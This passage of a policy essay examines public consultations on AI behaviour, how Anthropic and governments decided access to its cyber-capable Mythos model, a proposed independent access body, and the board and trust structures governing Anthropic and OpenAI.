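A harder problem is that the models are general-purpose. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), by Harini Suresh and colleagues, argues that people can take part more meaningfully in discussions about a particular field, such as healthcare, than in discussions about the underlying model. Anthropic's experiment fits this argument. Anthropic asked participants about chatbots in general, and they wrote mostly general statements, but the principle that was later used in a commercial model concerned an identifiable group of people.

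OpenAI's survey shows another reason, since companies guard some rules more closely than others. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, from defaults that users can change, such as tone, to limits that no user can override, such as those against helping to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's suggested changes to higher-ranked rules. This is reasonable, because 1,000 people recruited online shouldn't be able to repeal a ban on helping to build bombs. But the same policy would also make it harder for the public to tighten a limit, and it leaves people with the most influence over the settings they could already change.

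### Is this market research?

The Odyssean Institute makes this charge against OpenAI's grants, which it thinks look a lot like market research presented as a public good. In its view, OpenAI asked how systems like its own could improve democracy rather than how to develop them democratically, and so assumed that such systems would remain. It adds that the experiments had no connection with decisions about releases, where growth and revenue still came first. VentureBeat had asked in an early 2024 headline whether the work was more than public relations.

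Some of the later exercises fit the description better than the grants do. Participants in the industry-wide forum considered a question any product team would like answered: "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* used the results of Meta's 2023 forum to suggest that the advertising industry could benefit from campaigns that teach consumers about the technology. Anthropic ends its report on the American survey by saying that the more clearly companies measure the public's hopes and concerns, "the better we—and other companies—can meet them", and a company selling ordinary consumer goods could say much the same.

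In explaining why they consult the public, OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, and Anthropic says that companies shouldn't set the direction of AI alone. The companies can also point out that material from these exercises is public, whereas companies normally keep market research to themselves because it is valuable to competitors. OpenAI released its participants' answers, Anthropic and CIP released their votes and the code that processed them, and Stanford publishes the results of Meta's forums.

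OpenAI's refusals also count against the charge that it only wanted to know what would sell. People asked for tailored political content and erotica, and a company interested only in sales had every reason to provide them. OpenAI withheld both for safety reasons, at least for the time being. But this went against what participants had asked for, and they had no more control over the outcome than the subjects of a marketing survey would have had.

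A consultation differs from market research if it can lead a company to do something it would rather not do. Neither the disability principle nor the clearer wording on political content meets this standard. The disability principle was easy for Anthropic to adopt, and the company presumably agreed with it. No company has yet reported delaying a release, giving up revenue or dropping a product because of a public consultation.

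The choice of questions makes such an outcome unlikely. In October 2026 Austin criticised a remark by Sam Altman that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Supporters of assemblies would put that judgement to the public. CIP came closest to doing so in 2023, when it worked with OpenAI to have members of the public rank the risks of AI. But a company can't learn from a ranking how much of each risk people would tolerate, or when it should stop.

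The table lists the changes that the companies or outside observers have identified. The consultations may also have influenced staff in ways that nobody has documented.

| Consultation | Who set the remit | Did the result bind anyone? | Which decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–2025 | Meta, working with Stanford | No | None identified |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and CIP | No | Anthropic added one principle, on disability, to Claude's constitution |
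| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023–2024 | OpenAI set the theme and the teams designed the processes | No | OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team |
| STELA, 2024 | Google DeepMind researchers | No | None identified |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | OpenAI | No | OpenAI clarified some rules, including one on political content |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | Stanford and the companies | No | None identified |
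| Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 2025 | Anthropic | No | Anthropic planned a further study, on wellbeing |
| Anthropic's survey of Americans, 2025 | Anthropic | No | None identified |

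## Could the public decide who gets access to a powerful model?

The companies' consultations did not settle who should get access to a particular model. In 2026 Anthropic had to decide this for a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It chose which companies and public bodies could use the model to protect themselves, and the US government overruled some of its choices.

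### Use, inspection and possession

Access to a model can mean three different things, and they differ most in how easily someone can take the access back.

- Use. A customer sends requests to a model that runs on the company's computers or a cloud provider's. The company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account the same day.
- Inspection. Outside evaluators or governments test the model and its safeguards, often before release. Unless a law says otherwise, the developer decides whether to let them in and for how long.
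- Possession. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computers. Nobody can recall the copies, and whoever has one can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

If an assembly favoured wide access and then changed its mind after an attack, it could still restrict a model that people used only through the company, but not copies that people had already downloaded. Making a model as widely available as possible, which is one meaning of "democratising AI", can therefore end public control over it.

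### How Anthropic chose who could use Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic would give selected defenders access to the model so they could find and fix such flaws before attackers had similar models.

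Anthropic named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. The announcement gave no criteria for access other than the importance of an organisation's software. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, but Anthropic didn't explain how a hospital or a foreign government could apply.

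Many of the organisations left out spent two months pressing Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports.

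Europeans had no representative in either camp. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems their banks and governments use every day. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and with ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

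The next day Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a clearer standard. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic made these estimates itself, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

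A week later Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. The main difference is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them.

The split also meant that Anthropic had to decide how cautious the classifiers should be for everyone else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocked many requests that were probably harmless to catch more of the dangerous ones. A stricter setting gives attackers less help, but it also stops more students and programmers from doing ordinary security work. Engineers can measure how many harmless requests each setting blocks, but deciding how many are worth blocking is a question of values. By Anthropic's count, that decision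 affected hundreds of millions of people.

The export control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July, with a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests than before. It restored Mythos 5 only to a group of government-approved American organisations, and kept negotiating on behalf of the others, including its partners abroad.

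In October Anthropic replaced these arrangements with a programme that any security team can apply to. It has three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists five factors that affect eligibility:

- whether the organisation's work is defensive
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organisation is and what it does
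- the laws it operates under, and the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to share
- whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, which calls for more caution
- the level it has applied for.

The US government takes part in reviewing every new organisation that wants Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to reply within seven working days, and it can later narrow or withdraw access. Its guidance for rejected applicants explains why they may have failed but describes no way to appeal.

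Anthropic still divides access to its best model this way. Fable 5.2, released in November, is open to everyone, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version of the same underlying model that is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Applicants know far more about the rules than they did in April, but the published factors have no weights, so two reviewers could apply them to the same hospital and reach different decisions.

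### OpenAI's tiers and DeepSeek's download

OpenAI made a similar arrangement at about the same time. It vets security researchers and organisations, then gives those it accepts a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs and study malware. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on 30 April OpenAI had restricted an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

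Two companies offer such models, so an applicant rejected by one can try the other, and OpenAI's offer to the Commission may have put some pressure on Anthropic. But this is a weak check when both companies use similar rules and answer to the same government. The government had requested the limited release of GPT-5.6, which was part of what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Both companies also profit from selective access. They can sell a dangerous capability to security firms, which may then make better products than rivals without it.

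The Chinese company DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025, when it published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to copy and modify without applying. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argues that attempts to enforce European rules against DeepSeek achieved little because the weights spread as copied files. Downloadable weights are the most dependable kind of access for an organisation that Anthropic would reject, because no company or government can withdraw them, but they are equally dependable for a criminal. Defenders also have to check and fix every flaw, which Anthropic now considers the slowest part of the work, while an attacker may need only one that is still unrepaired.

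Open weights also limit how long a decision about Mythos will matter. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Once anyone can download such a model, careful vetting of Mythos users will protect very few people. Open models already have some lesser abilities. When Anthropic studied the software flaws that had led to Fable's suspension, it found that several weaker models could identify them too, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. If the public could control only one decision about access, it would be better to control whether weights are released than who belongs to Glasswing.

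### Does a company have the standing to choose?

One argument against letting a company choose is that its decision affects the people who depend on the organisations it turns away. While few organisations have a model like Mythos, those that do can repair their software before attackers find the flaws. By choosing who gets access first, Anthropic also decides whose banks and hospitals stay exposed for longer. Governments make comparable choices when they ration vaccines, and voters can punish them for choosing badly, but the customers of a water company in Kenya have no way to hold Anthropic to account.

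Anthropic could reply that businesses are normally free to choose their customers. This is a good reply when a rejected customer can buy something equivalent elsewhere, but a much weaker one when there is no equivalent and a refusal endangers people who never applied, such as patients. Anthropic's lead may last less than a year, but the company expects to face the same choice again when models gain other abilities that help both attackers and defenders.

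In June the US government excluded all foreigners regardless of need, which is a reason not to let it decide who gets access. CEPS complains that it closed off access overnight "with absolutely no European say at all". An outside body would need to give foreigners some say too.

There are also four practical reasons for leaving the choice with the company.

The most obvious problem is speed. If Anthropic had commissioned an assembly on the day it announced Glasswing, organisers following DemocracyNext's timetable would hardly have begun recruiting members by the time Fable came out. An assembly would have to set its criteria in advance for a type of ability, such as hacking, rather than for one model. Trained staff could then apply them in days. Anthropic took eight weeks to move from its first group of Glasswing partners to its second, so an outside body with its rules ready wouldn't necessarily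 have been slower.

Secrecy matters because an application may describe an organisation's defences and its unfixed flaws. An assembly can decide what kind of applicant should come first without seeing these details, but the staff who judge applications need them.

Liability is harder to settle. Suppose an outside body makes Anthropic accept a customer, and the customer uses the model to attack a power grid. Anthropic would object to paying for a decision it opposed. A law could protect it from such claims, but complete protection would give it less reason to watch for misuse. As a compromise, the outside body could be answerable for admitting the customer, while Anthropic remains liable if it runs its safeguards badly or ignores signs of misuse. Anthropic keeps most Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can monitor them, so it will probably notice an attack first. It should therefore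 be able to suspend a customer at once, but have to justify the suspension to the outside body within a few days.

The last concern is that attackers could use published criteria to write convincing applications. But Anthropic already publishes its five factors, and banks publish their lending rules without revealing how they detect fraud. A list of rejected applicants would be more dangerous, because criminals could use it to see which organisations had failed to get help. An access body could instead publish only the total number of refusals for each region and industry.

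### A process in four parts

These constraints suggest an arrangement in which an assembly sets the criteria and priorities and an independent body applies them. Rejected applicants could appeal, and a second panel of citizens would review a sample of the decisions. This follows the division of labour Xiyue proposes, in which the public sets values beforehand and reviews conduct afterwards.

The assembly would need to settle questions such as whether a threat to a few people's lives outweighs an inconvenience to many, how much risk of misuse is acceptable, and whether police forces should qualify. It would also have to rank applicants, because Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools, and vetting takes time. The standard that Anthropic described in June gives prominence to the number of people an attack could affect. An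 assembly might prefer a fuller measure:

priority = people affected × harm to each person × fall in the chance of a serious attack

The assembly would set the harm to each person, and experts would estimate the other two numbers.

A separate body would then check each applicant and apply the ranking. Its staff would need security clearance, and its funding should come from a levy that no single developer could cut off. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent third-party body might be ideal to host this kind of large cybersecurity project, but it didn't propose giving such a body control over access.

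A rejected applicant would receive written reasons and could appeal to people who had no part in the first decision. Appeals can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because nobody would appeal if the body mistakenly approved a front company for criminals. The reviewing panel should therefore review a random sample of approvals as well as refusals.

The sample can be quite small. If 5 per cent of approvals are mistaken, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is

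1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

A sample of that size is much worse at detecting unfairness towards a small group. Suppose the body has refused 1,000 applicants, 40 of them from low-income countries, and half of those 40 refusals were wrong. A random sample of 60 would include only two or three of the 40, too few to reveal a pattern. The panel would do better to examine all 40.

### A hospital network applies

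A hypothetical network of 40 hospitals in a low-income country serves six million people and employs two security specialists. The local firm that wrote its patient records system 15 years ago has since closed, so no vendor will find and fix the system's flaws.

The network's work clearly counts as defensive under Anthropic's current rules. But the network may struggle to prove its identity if official registers are incomplete, and Anthropic might worry that the country's government could force staff to hand over their access. The network would also need phishing-resistant logins by 15 December, even for the lowest level. Each requirement is reasonable, but together they favour wealthy organisations in countries with reliable institutions, and those organisations often have other ways to protect themselves.

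Now suppose an assembly has decided that losing hospital care is 20 times as bad for a person as losing access to electronic payments for a few days. The network is competing for attention with a payments company that serves 100 million people. If access to Mythos would cut the chance of a serious attack by five percentage points in each case, the scores are:

- payments company: 100 million × 1 × 0.05 = 5 million
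- hospital network: 6 million × 20 × 0.05 = 6 million

The hospitals come first, but the body's experts point out that two specialists couldn't repair most of the flaws Mythos would find. They estimate that access would cut the chance of an attack by only one point, which lowers the network's score to 1.2 million. The body rejects the application and gives this reason.

The network appeals with a different plan, in which a vetted security firm would run the model on its behalf. Anthropic already accepts applications for such managed services, in which the firm's staff use the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or corrected code. With the firm's engineers doing the repairs, the experts now expect a fall of four points, and the score rises to 4.8 million. The hospitals would have no direct access to the model for their government to seize. The appeal panel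 approves the new plan.

The hospitals still have to pay for it. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, and the firm's engineers would probably cost much more. Without a fund for poor applicants, the network might have a right to access that it can't afford to use. A year later, the reviewing panel might find that other rejected hospitals gave up because they had never heard of managed services. It could tell the body to suggest that option with every refusal.

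This outcome depends on the factor of 20. An assembly of Americans might have chosen a lower factor or ranked American applicants first, and none of the network's patients would have had a vote. The US government could also overrule the outcome by stopping the firm from serving foreign hospitals, and Anthropic could overrule it by leaving the scheme, unless a contract or a law bound the company to stay.

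### What a parliament could add

MPs from three parties on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have examined the legal powers that a public body would need. Their report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Britain has no legislation designed for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to let the institute see a model before release, or act if the institute considers it more dangerous than they do.

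Three of the gaps correspond to the three kinds of access:

- Britain has no statutory power to obtain access to models for inspection. With one, an access body could test a model itself and wouldn't have to trust the developer's description.
- It lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. These would let a public body end a model's use, at least in Britain, when the company disagreed.
- It has insufficient safeguards against irreversible release. One possible safeguard is to keep weights private unless a public body approves their release. If the body is too cautious, it can change its mind later, but it can't undo a release.

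The committee wants decisions about acceptable risk to rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. An assembly could advise ministers under such a system, but ministers would make the final decision. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe deployments, as long as the law sets out a transparent and fair process for using it.

A power to stop deployment wouldn't have helped the hospital network, because that power can only take access away. An applicant that Anthropic had refused could get Mythos only if a law required the company to serve everyone who met the public criteria, much as many countries require electricity suppliers to connect any household. Such a duty would give the public more control over access than a veto would, and companies would probably resist it more.

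The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, has some hope that its ideas will be adopted. He says in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the prime minister took up many of the report's principles on 30 November. But as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by not selling it there. A British law also could not have restored Mythos 5 to a British hospital in June, because the order to withdraw it came from Washington.

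## Who chooses the boards of AI companies today, and what can those boards stop?

A company's board can stop it from releasing a model anywhere in the world, which no British law can do. A trust, rather than ordinary shareholders, chooses the majority of Anthropic's board, and a non-profit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. The public elects neither the trust nor the foundation, but each has formal power over its company's chief executive.

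### How Anthropic's trustees choose directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that companies often pay directors in shares, which ties their interests to those of the investors who elect them. Anthropic created its Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and three later, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

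The trustees now choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains that the Trust elects and removes these four directors through a single special share. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on other general shareholder matters.

The Trust has five seats. One was empty when *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the trustees in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

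Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out. Some reformers want the public to elect them instead. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect its mission or make the Trust less independent. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

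The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) has a different complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the expertise trustees should have, but none of the four trustees built a career in it. This might matter less because trustees choose directors and don't review models, though they still have to recognise when a director has misjudged a danger.

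### The founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which divide up the votes as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 per cent |
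| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

Selling more shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own only about a tenth of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own shares. They would keep their voting majority even after giving those shares away. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on.

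While all seven founders remain, four must agree on how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so other shareholders can decide the matter. The number of founders needed to control the share falls as founders leave. Once only three remain, two of them can cast 50.1 per cent of the vote, and those two could be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair.

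The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used this system to deter hostile takeovers, because a buyer couldn't replace every director at one election.

### What each group at Anthropic can do alone

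- The trustees can replace four directors at any time, and the founders can't stop them. They can't run the company. As Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes, the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.
- Any four directors who vote together can dismiss the chief executive or order him to hold back a model.
- Four founders can elect three directors and win or defeat any general shareholder resolution. They can't remove the Trust's directors or order the board to release a model.
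- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve most releases without asking anybody.
- Public shareholders can't make or block any of these decisions.

Under Delaware law, a company's board and its shareholders must normally both approve a merger. Either the Trust's directors or the founders can therefore block a sale of Anthropic.

If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the Trust could directly block it only in the one case where the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Trust to approve a risk report. The board can amend that policy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust more broadly as able to stop company decisions.

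In other cases the trustees have to persuade their directors to intervene, or replace them with people who will. The new directors could then overrule Amodei or dismiss him. This takes time, and the trustees first have to find out about the danger. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a release.

The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board in early October, before the flotation. One of the Trust's directors had resigned in May, and the trustees hadn't yet appointed a replacement. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. If the board had split along those lines over a release, Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

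The structure works much better against investors. If they wanted Amodei to release a model he preferred to hold back, they couldn't outvote the founders or replace the board. Amodei paused general releases only 11 days after Anthropic went public, and shareholders who disliked the pause could do little except sell. Investors in an ordinary company can threaten the chief executive's job, but at Anthropic only the Trust's directors can carry out a similar threat.

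### Who can change Anthropic's structure

According to loops, before the flotation Anthropic could convert the Trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trustees and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. But Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The post argued that Anthropic should publish the agreement governing the Trust, since outsiders couldn't tell how such a change would work.

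The new share classes give employees a role. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Stokel-Walker emphasises that the structure is hard to change because several parties have to agree. Both can be right. The parties would find it hard to agree over an ordinary dispute, but they might quickly agree to overrule the Trust if it used its strongest power to try to remove a popular chief executive.

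According to the prospectus, the Trust could also lose its share altogether. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the company's rules would still require directors to follow its public benefit provisions, KSL reports. But the share's new owner could remove those directors.

Anthropic has also given up some ordinary safeguards. Because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. Anthropic has used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on that committee. Its separate safety and risk committee has no founders. In October, that committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills.

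### The OpenAI Foundation and its agreements

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26 per cent of the company but appoints and can remove every director. Other investors own the rest but elect no directors. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum with the attorney general of California, who supervises charities there and could have opposed the restructuring in court. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also reviewed the restructuring and set similar conditions. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security.

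The powers over a release are as follows:

- Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough.
- The company's board can reverse his decision or dismiss him.
- The Foundation can replace the company's board.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

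The power of OpenAI's committee to halt a release is the most direct check on a chief executive at either OpenAI or Anthropic. The committee can stop one model without replacing anybody, while Anthropic's trustees usually have to act through directors. But if the committee does nothing, Altman's decision stands, and the committee depends largely on the company's staff to learn that anything is wrong. Halting a release also wouldn't necessarily stop OpenAI from using the model internally.

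Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If that board neglected the mission, those directors would have to judge their own conduct. Altman belonged to both boards at the time of the restructuring. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still prefers the settlement to earlier proposals, under which the Foundation would mainly have given out grants.

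OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the Foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote. These appointments give the Foundation people who can hear what the company's directors are told without sharing responsibility for their decisions. But the Foundation, unlike Anthropic's Trust, has a financial stake in the company it oversees. That 26 per cent stake pays for its charitable work, so even a director with no personal investment might hesitate to halt a profitable model.

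OpenAI can't abandon its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware as easily as it can rewrite its safety framework, because they could sue if it broke them. Voters elect both officials, so people in those states have a slight, indirect influence over OpenAI that the rest of the world doesn't have. But an attorney general can choose not to act, or agree to looser terms.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman as a test

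In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to use its greatest formal power, the power to dismiss the chief executive. A non-profit board of six controlled the company, and Microsoft and the other investors elected none of its members. Two of the six were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founder Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do this, and no shareholder vote could reverse it.

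Four days later Altman was on his way back. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and investors had pressed for his return. Many employees had a financial stake too, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the employees had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The directors gave in, and most of those who had dismissed Altman lost their seats.

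OpenAI's staff had no vote on the board, but they protected the chief executive by threatening to withhold their cooperation. If AI makes such cooperation unnecessary, as Forethought fears, a similar threat would be less effective. This would help a future board only if the board, rather than the chief executive, controlled the AI systems.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal. The investigators found that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct hadn't required it. They also criticised the directors for acting in haste and giving him no chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed the evidence.

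Fortune gives more weight to safety, citing reports that safety concerns partly motivated the board and describing the directors who left as "safety-focused". This explanation is hard to separate from the investigators', though it seems to contradict it. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors who don't believe what a chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe, even if no particular model worries them.

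People also disagree about whether the outcome was a failure. To those who wanted the board to restrain OpenAI, the outcome showed that employees and investors could undo a lawful decision within days. Landemore and Tasioulas argue that the board gave way so easily because it lacked legitimacy. But a critic of such boards could say that four people whom nobody could vote out had made a serious mistake, and that everyone else was right to correct it.

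Fortune quotes one such critic on the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned the company but couldn't easily remove its independent board. The directors "could do whatever they wanted", he complained, however much damage they did to Unilever. His objection applies to OpenAI's old board and to Anthropic's Trust. It is strongest when independent directors harm the company for no good reason, and weakest when they stop the company from harming people who have no say in it.

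None of these readings suggests that legal authority alone is enough for a board to dismiss a chief executive. The board also needs reasons it can explain in public, a credible successor and enough employees who will stay. Anthropic's trustees might have a harder time than OpenAI's directors did. Altman had no controlling share behind him in 2023, whereas Amodei's co-founders could keep filling three board seats and ask employees to help them overrule the Trust.

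### Founder control at other companies

Anthropic's founders are following a common practice in giving themselves extra votes. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting rights at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. An item on the investing platform Webull describes a similar arrangement for Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, is a conventional for-profit corporation.

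| Company | Who has special voting power | What happens if the board opposes the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held a narrow majority of the votes between them | The board can dismiss the chief executive, who is not a founder, but it needs the founders' support to survive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who controls a majority of the votes | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
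| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, the chief executive, who has significant voting power | Musk can use his votes against the directors |

None of these companies has a counterpart to Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Meta's directors supervise Zuckerberg but keep their seats only as long as he wants them to. Anthropic's directors can outvote Amodei without risking their seats, provided the trustees support them.

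### Can anyone enforce a company's mission?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry's power, published it on the day Anthropic went public. All three companies promise to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" whatever their legal structure. Training and running models costs so much that the companies must keep raising money, and it isn't clear that any of them has good reason to put its mission first when that would be expensive.

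Anthropic's directors face financial pressure even if no investor can vote them out, because the company still has to pay for its data centres if they hold back a model. It made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It has about $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz, but has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience.

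Lévesque's conclusion is probably too strong, because Anthropic announced its pause less than two weeks later, and holding back new models was very unlikely to be the most profitable choice in the short run. But Amodei announced the pause, and he might have done the same at a company with an ordinary board. The pause is evidence that a chief executive can sometimes put safety before revenue, but it doesn't show that the Trust could make an unwilling one do so.

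Shareholders can also go to court to enforce a company's mission, and the flotation has made this easier. Under Delaware law, they must normally hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, individually or together, to sue over a public benefit corporation's mission. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic, that would be $30 billion worth of shares, but for a listed company $2 million worth is enough.

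Winning such a case would still be hard. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board that released a dangerous model after reading a careful risk report would probably pass. People harmed by the model would have no right to sue over the balance unless they owned enough shares, though they might be able to claim damages on other grounds.

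### How much independence limits a chief executive

Trustees and non-profit directors can dismiss a chief executive whom investors would have kept, and that power may influence decisions even if they never use it. Amodei has to consider whether four directors would support him, and Altman has to consider whether Kolter's committee would stop a release, checks that an ordinary founder-controlled company doesn't have.

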